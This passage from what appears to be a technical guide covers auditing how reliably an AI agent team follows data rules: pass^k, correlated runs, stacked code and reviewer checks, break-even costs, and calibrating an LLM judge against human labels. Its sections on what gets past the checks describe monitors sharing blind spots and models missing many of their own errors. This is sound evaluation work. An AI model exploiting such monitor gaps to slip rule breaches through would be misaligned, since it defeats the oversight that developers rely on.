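Steps in the same run are rarely independent. With the same 99% per step, the share of clean runs could be as low as 50%, if no run has more than one breach, or as high as 99%, if the breaches all fall in the same few runs. Counting breaches per run is safer than calculating them from a rate per step.

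Repeating the same case answers a different question, which is whether the team can do the same job reliably. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that all of *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If a task has *n* attempts and *c* of them succeed, its estimate is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. If the revenue team handles a table correctly in 4 of 5 attempts, pass^3 for that table is 4/10, or 40%. The similar-looking pass@k measures the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. That suits a search for a solution that someone will check, but a team with data rules needs every attempt to comply.

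Two teams with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. If one team has an 80% chance of success on every table, its chance of succeeding five times in a row (pass^5) is about 33%. If another always succeeds on 80% of the tables and always fails on the rest, its pass^5 is 80%. Because the first team could fail on any table and the second fails only on certain ones, the second team's developer can look for what those tables have in common.

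Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of tasks on all 20 attempts. Its failures were concentrated in particular tasks, because if every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have completed almost none of them all 20 times. Kimi K3 was less consistent. It succeeded in 57.4% of attempts but completed only 17.6% of tasks every time. An audit should count an attempt as successful only if the team did the work and broke no rule.

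Each attempt has to start from the same state. Li and colleagues reset the database and the tool session for each attempt, because leftover data would make the attempts depend on one another. If a CrewAI team has shared memory, that has to be reset too, or the agents may imitate a note from the first attempt in the second.

Repeated runs of the same case add less information than new cases, though, because attempts at the same table tend to succeed or fail together. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard correction that divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per case and ρ is the correlation between them. With 40 tables, 5 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 runs give about as much information as 67 independent ones. If none had a breach, the upper limit on the breach rate would be about 4.5% instead of 1.5%.

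A correlation of 0.5 is realistic in at least one related setting. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between an automatic checker's errors on eight answers to the same prompt, so the eight carried as much information as 1.7 independent answers. Tables generated from the same template may be correlated too, which would make two hundred variations on three templates weaker evidence than two hundred independent tables would be. Corrections for this correlation become unreliable with few sources, and *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that they then tend to understate the uncertainty.

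### What gets past the checks

The risk that remains is the breach rate multiplied by the share of breaches that the checks miss. Per 1,000 runs, with breaches in 5% of them, the illustrative figures are:

| Checks | Breaches that remain | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5% |
| A reviewer that approves half of them | 25 | 2.5% |
| Code that catches 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| Both, if they fail independently | 2.5 | 0.25% |
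| Both, if the reviewer approves everything the code misses | 5 | 0.5% |

The last two rows use the same code and the same reviewer. The correct formula for two checks is

P(breach) × P(code misses it) × P(reviewer approves it, given that the code missed it).

The last factor is 50% only if the reviewer does as well on breaches the code misses as on the others. It often does worse, because the code has already removed the easy ones. The remaining breaches, such as a false claim written in prose, may also seem reasonable to a reviewer.

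*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) describes this selection effect for chains of model-based checks and cites an example of a shared blind spot. When 14 open models checked their own work, they missed an average of 64.5% of their errors, but they caught the same errors when someone else presented them. A shared faulty source, such as the table containing 162, has a similar effect.

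The developer can measure the overlap by running the code and the reviewer separately on the 90 drafts with a breach from the version without the rule, so that the reviewer also checks the drafts that the code rejects. The number of drafts that both miss replaces the assumption of independence. The breaches in these 90 drafts may be easier to catch than the rarer ones that occur when the prompt states the rule, so any breaches from the prompt-only version belong in the test too.

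### When a prompt-only rule is enough

A check prevents some losses but also blocks some good notes, and it takes time to build and run. Let *b* be the breach rate with the prompt alone, *c* the share of breaches the check catches and *f* the share of good notes it blocks. Let *L* be the cost of a published breach, *W* the cost of a blocked good note, and *K* the cost of the check per run, including a share of the work of building it. A prompt-only rule is then enough if

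*b* × *c* × *L* ≤ (1 − *b*) × *f* × *W* + *K*.

Solving for *b* gives the highest breach rate at which the check isn't worth adding:

*b* = (*f* × *W* + *K*) / (*c* × *L* + *f* × *W*).

Suppose a published breach costs $200, blocking a good note costs $10 of someone's time, and the check costs $1 per run. If the check catches 90% of breaches and blocks 2% of good notes, it breaks even at a breach rate of 1.20/180.20, or about 0.67%. At the 5% breach rate with prompts alone, the check saves about $9 per run and costs about $1.20.

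Even the better prompt's record of no breaches in 200 runs wouldn't justify removing this check, because its true breach rate could still be 1.5%. The developer would need about 450 runs without a breach to rule out rates above 0.67%. But if the team writes only four notes a year and the check costs $400 a year to build and maintain, *K* rises to $100 per note and the break-even rate to 56%, which makes a sentence in the prompt the cheaper choice.

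The formula works for losses that a business can absorb and average over many runs, but not for a rule against deleting the source data. Rabanser and colleagues also calculate risk as the probability of a violation times its severity, but they keep the result out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and otherwise causes a catastrophe would still have a good average. For rules like the one against deletion, the developer should remove the agent's permission without waiting for an audit.

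### Checking the model that judges the notes

To check claims made in words, the audit may need a model as a judge. The judge will make some errors, so the developer has to compare its verdicts with human labels.

First, two people should label a sample of notes without seeing the judge's verdicts, each other's labels or which version of the team wrote each note. If they often disagree, the question is too vague for the judge as well. In Im's study, two annotators discussed what counted as complying with the policy and then labelled the conversations again, but their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was still only 0.31. People are less likely to disagree about a narrow question on one sentence than about "Does the note comply with the data rules?"

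Arawjo advises drawing the notes at random, labelling at least 30 for each version of the team, and using different notes to tune the judge's prompt. With a breach rate of 5%, however, 30 random notes will contain only one or two breaches. The developer should label additional notes with known breaches to see how many the judge misses. Suppose the labelled set contains 60 notes with a breach and 140 without:

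| Human label | Judge reports a breach | Judge reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 48 | 12 |
| No breach | 7 | 133 |

The judge catches 80% of breaches (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of good notes (its specificity), so its false alarm rate is 5%. Its kappa is about 0.77, above Arawjo's minimum of 0.61.

The judge's raw count would nevertheless be badly wrong. If 5% of the notes in the audit contain a breach, the judge reports

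0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 8.75%,

and more than half of those reports are false alarms. The developer can recover the true rate by subtracting the false alarm rate from the reported rate and dividing by the difference between sensitivity and false alarm rate:

(8.75 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 5%.

The 80% and the 5% are estimates from a sample, so the corrected rate is less certain than a rate based on the same number of human labels.

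Arawjo insists on a correction no matter how high the agreement is. In one simulation, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 led to false findings of a difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Arawjo's free software, evalstats, uses a related method that estimates the judge's bias from the randomly chosen labels.

A correction estimated on one version of the team may not fit another. For example, the number check removes the breaches that are easiest to see, so the judge will probably miss a larger share of those that remain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says using one calibration for several models needs justification.

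### When to run the audit again

An audit's results apply only to the combination of model, prompts, tools and framework version that was tested. A new model may follow a rule less well, and a new CrewAI release may change the prompt text around the rule. Changing any part of the combination, or adding a source of data, requires new runs. If the judge's model changes, its labels also have to be compared with human labels again.

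A full audit after every small edit would be excessive, so the developer can keep 50 of the most tempting tables as a quick test. If an edit raises the breach rate to 5%, the quick test has a 92% chance of showing at least one breach. If the rate is 1%, the test will show no breaches about 60% of the time, so passing it can't replace the full audit before a new model goes into use.

A developer can test a new rule on stored traces, so it doesn't necessarily require new runs. Im suggests recomputing the results from stored traces with each new version of the software and sending a person only the labels that changed. For rules that need a model's judgment, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (*Write Once, Check Many*, 2026) had one model turn each trace into a record of the agent's actions and their outcomes before anyone had specified the rules. A second, small model then checked new rules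 using only that record, and did at least as well as when it read the full traces.

Stored traces show only how the old team behaved. Adding the new rule to the prompt may change how the agents behave, and measuring that change requires new runs.
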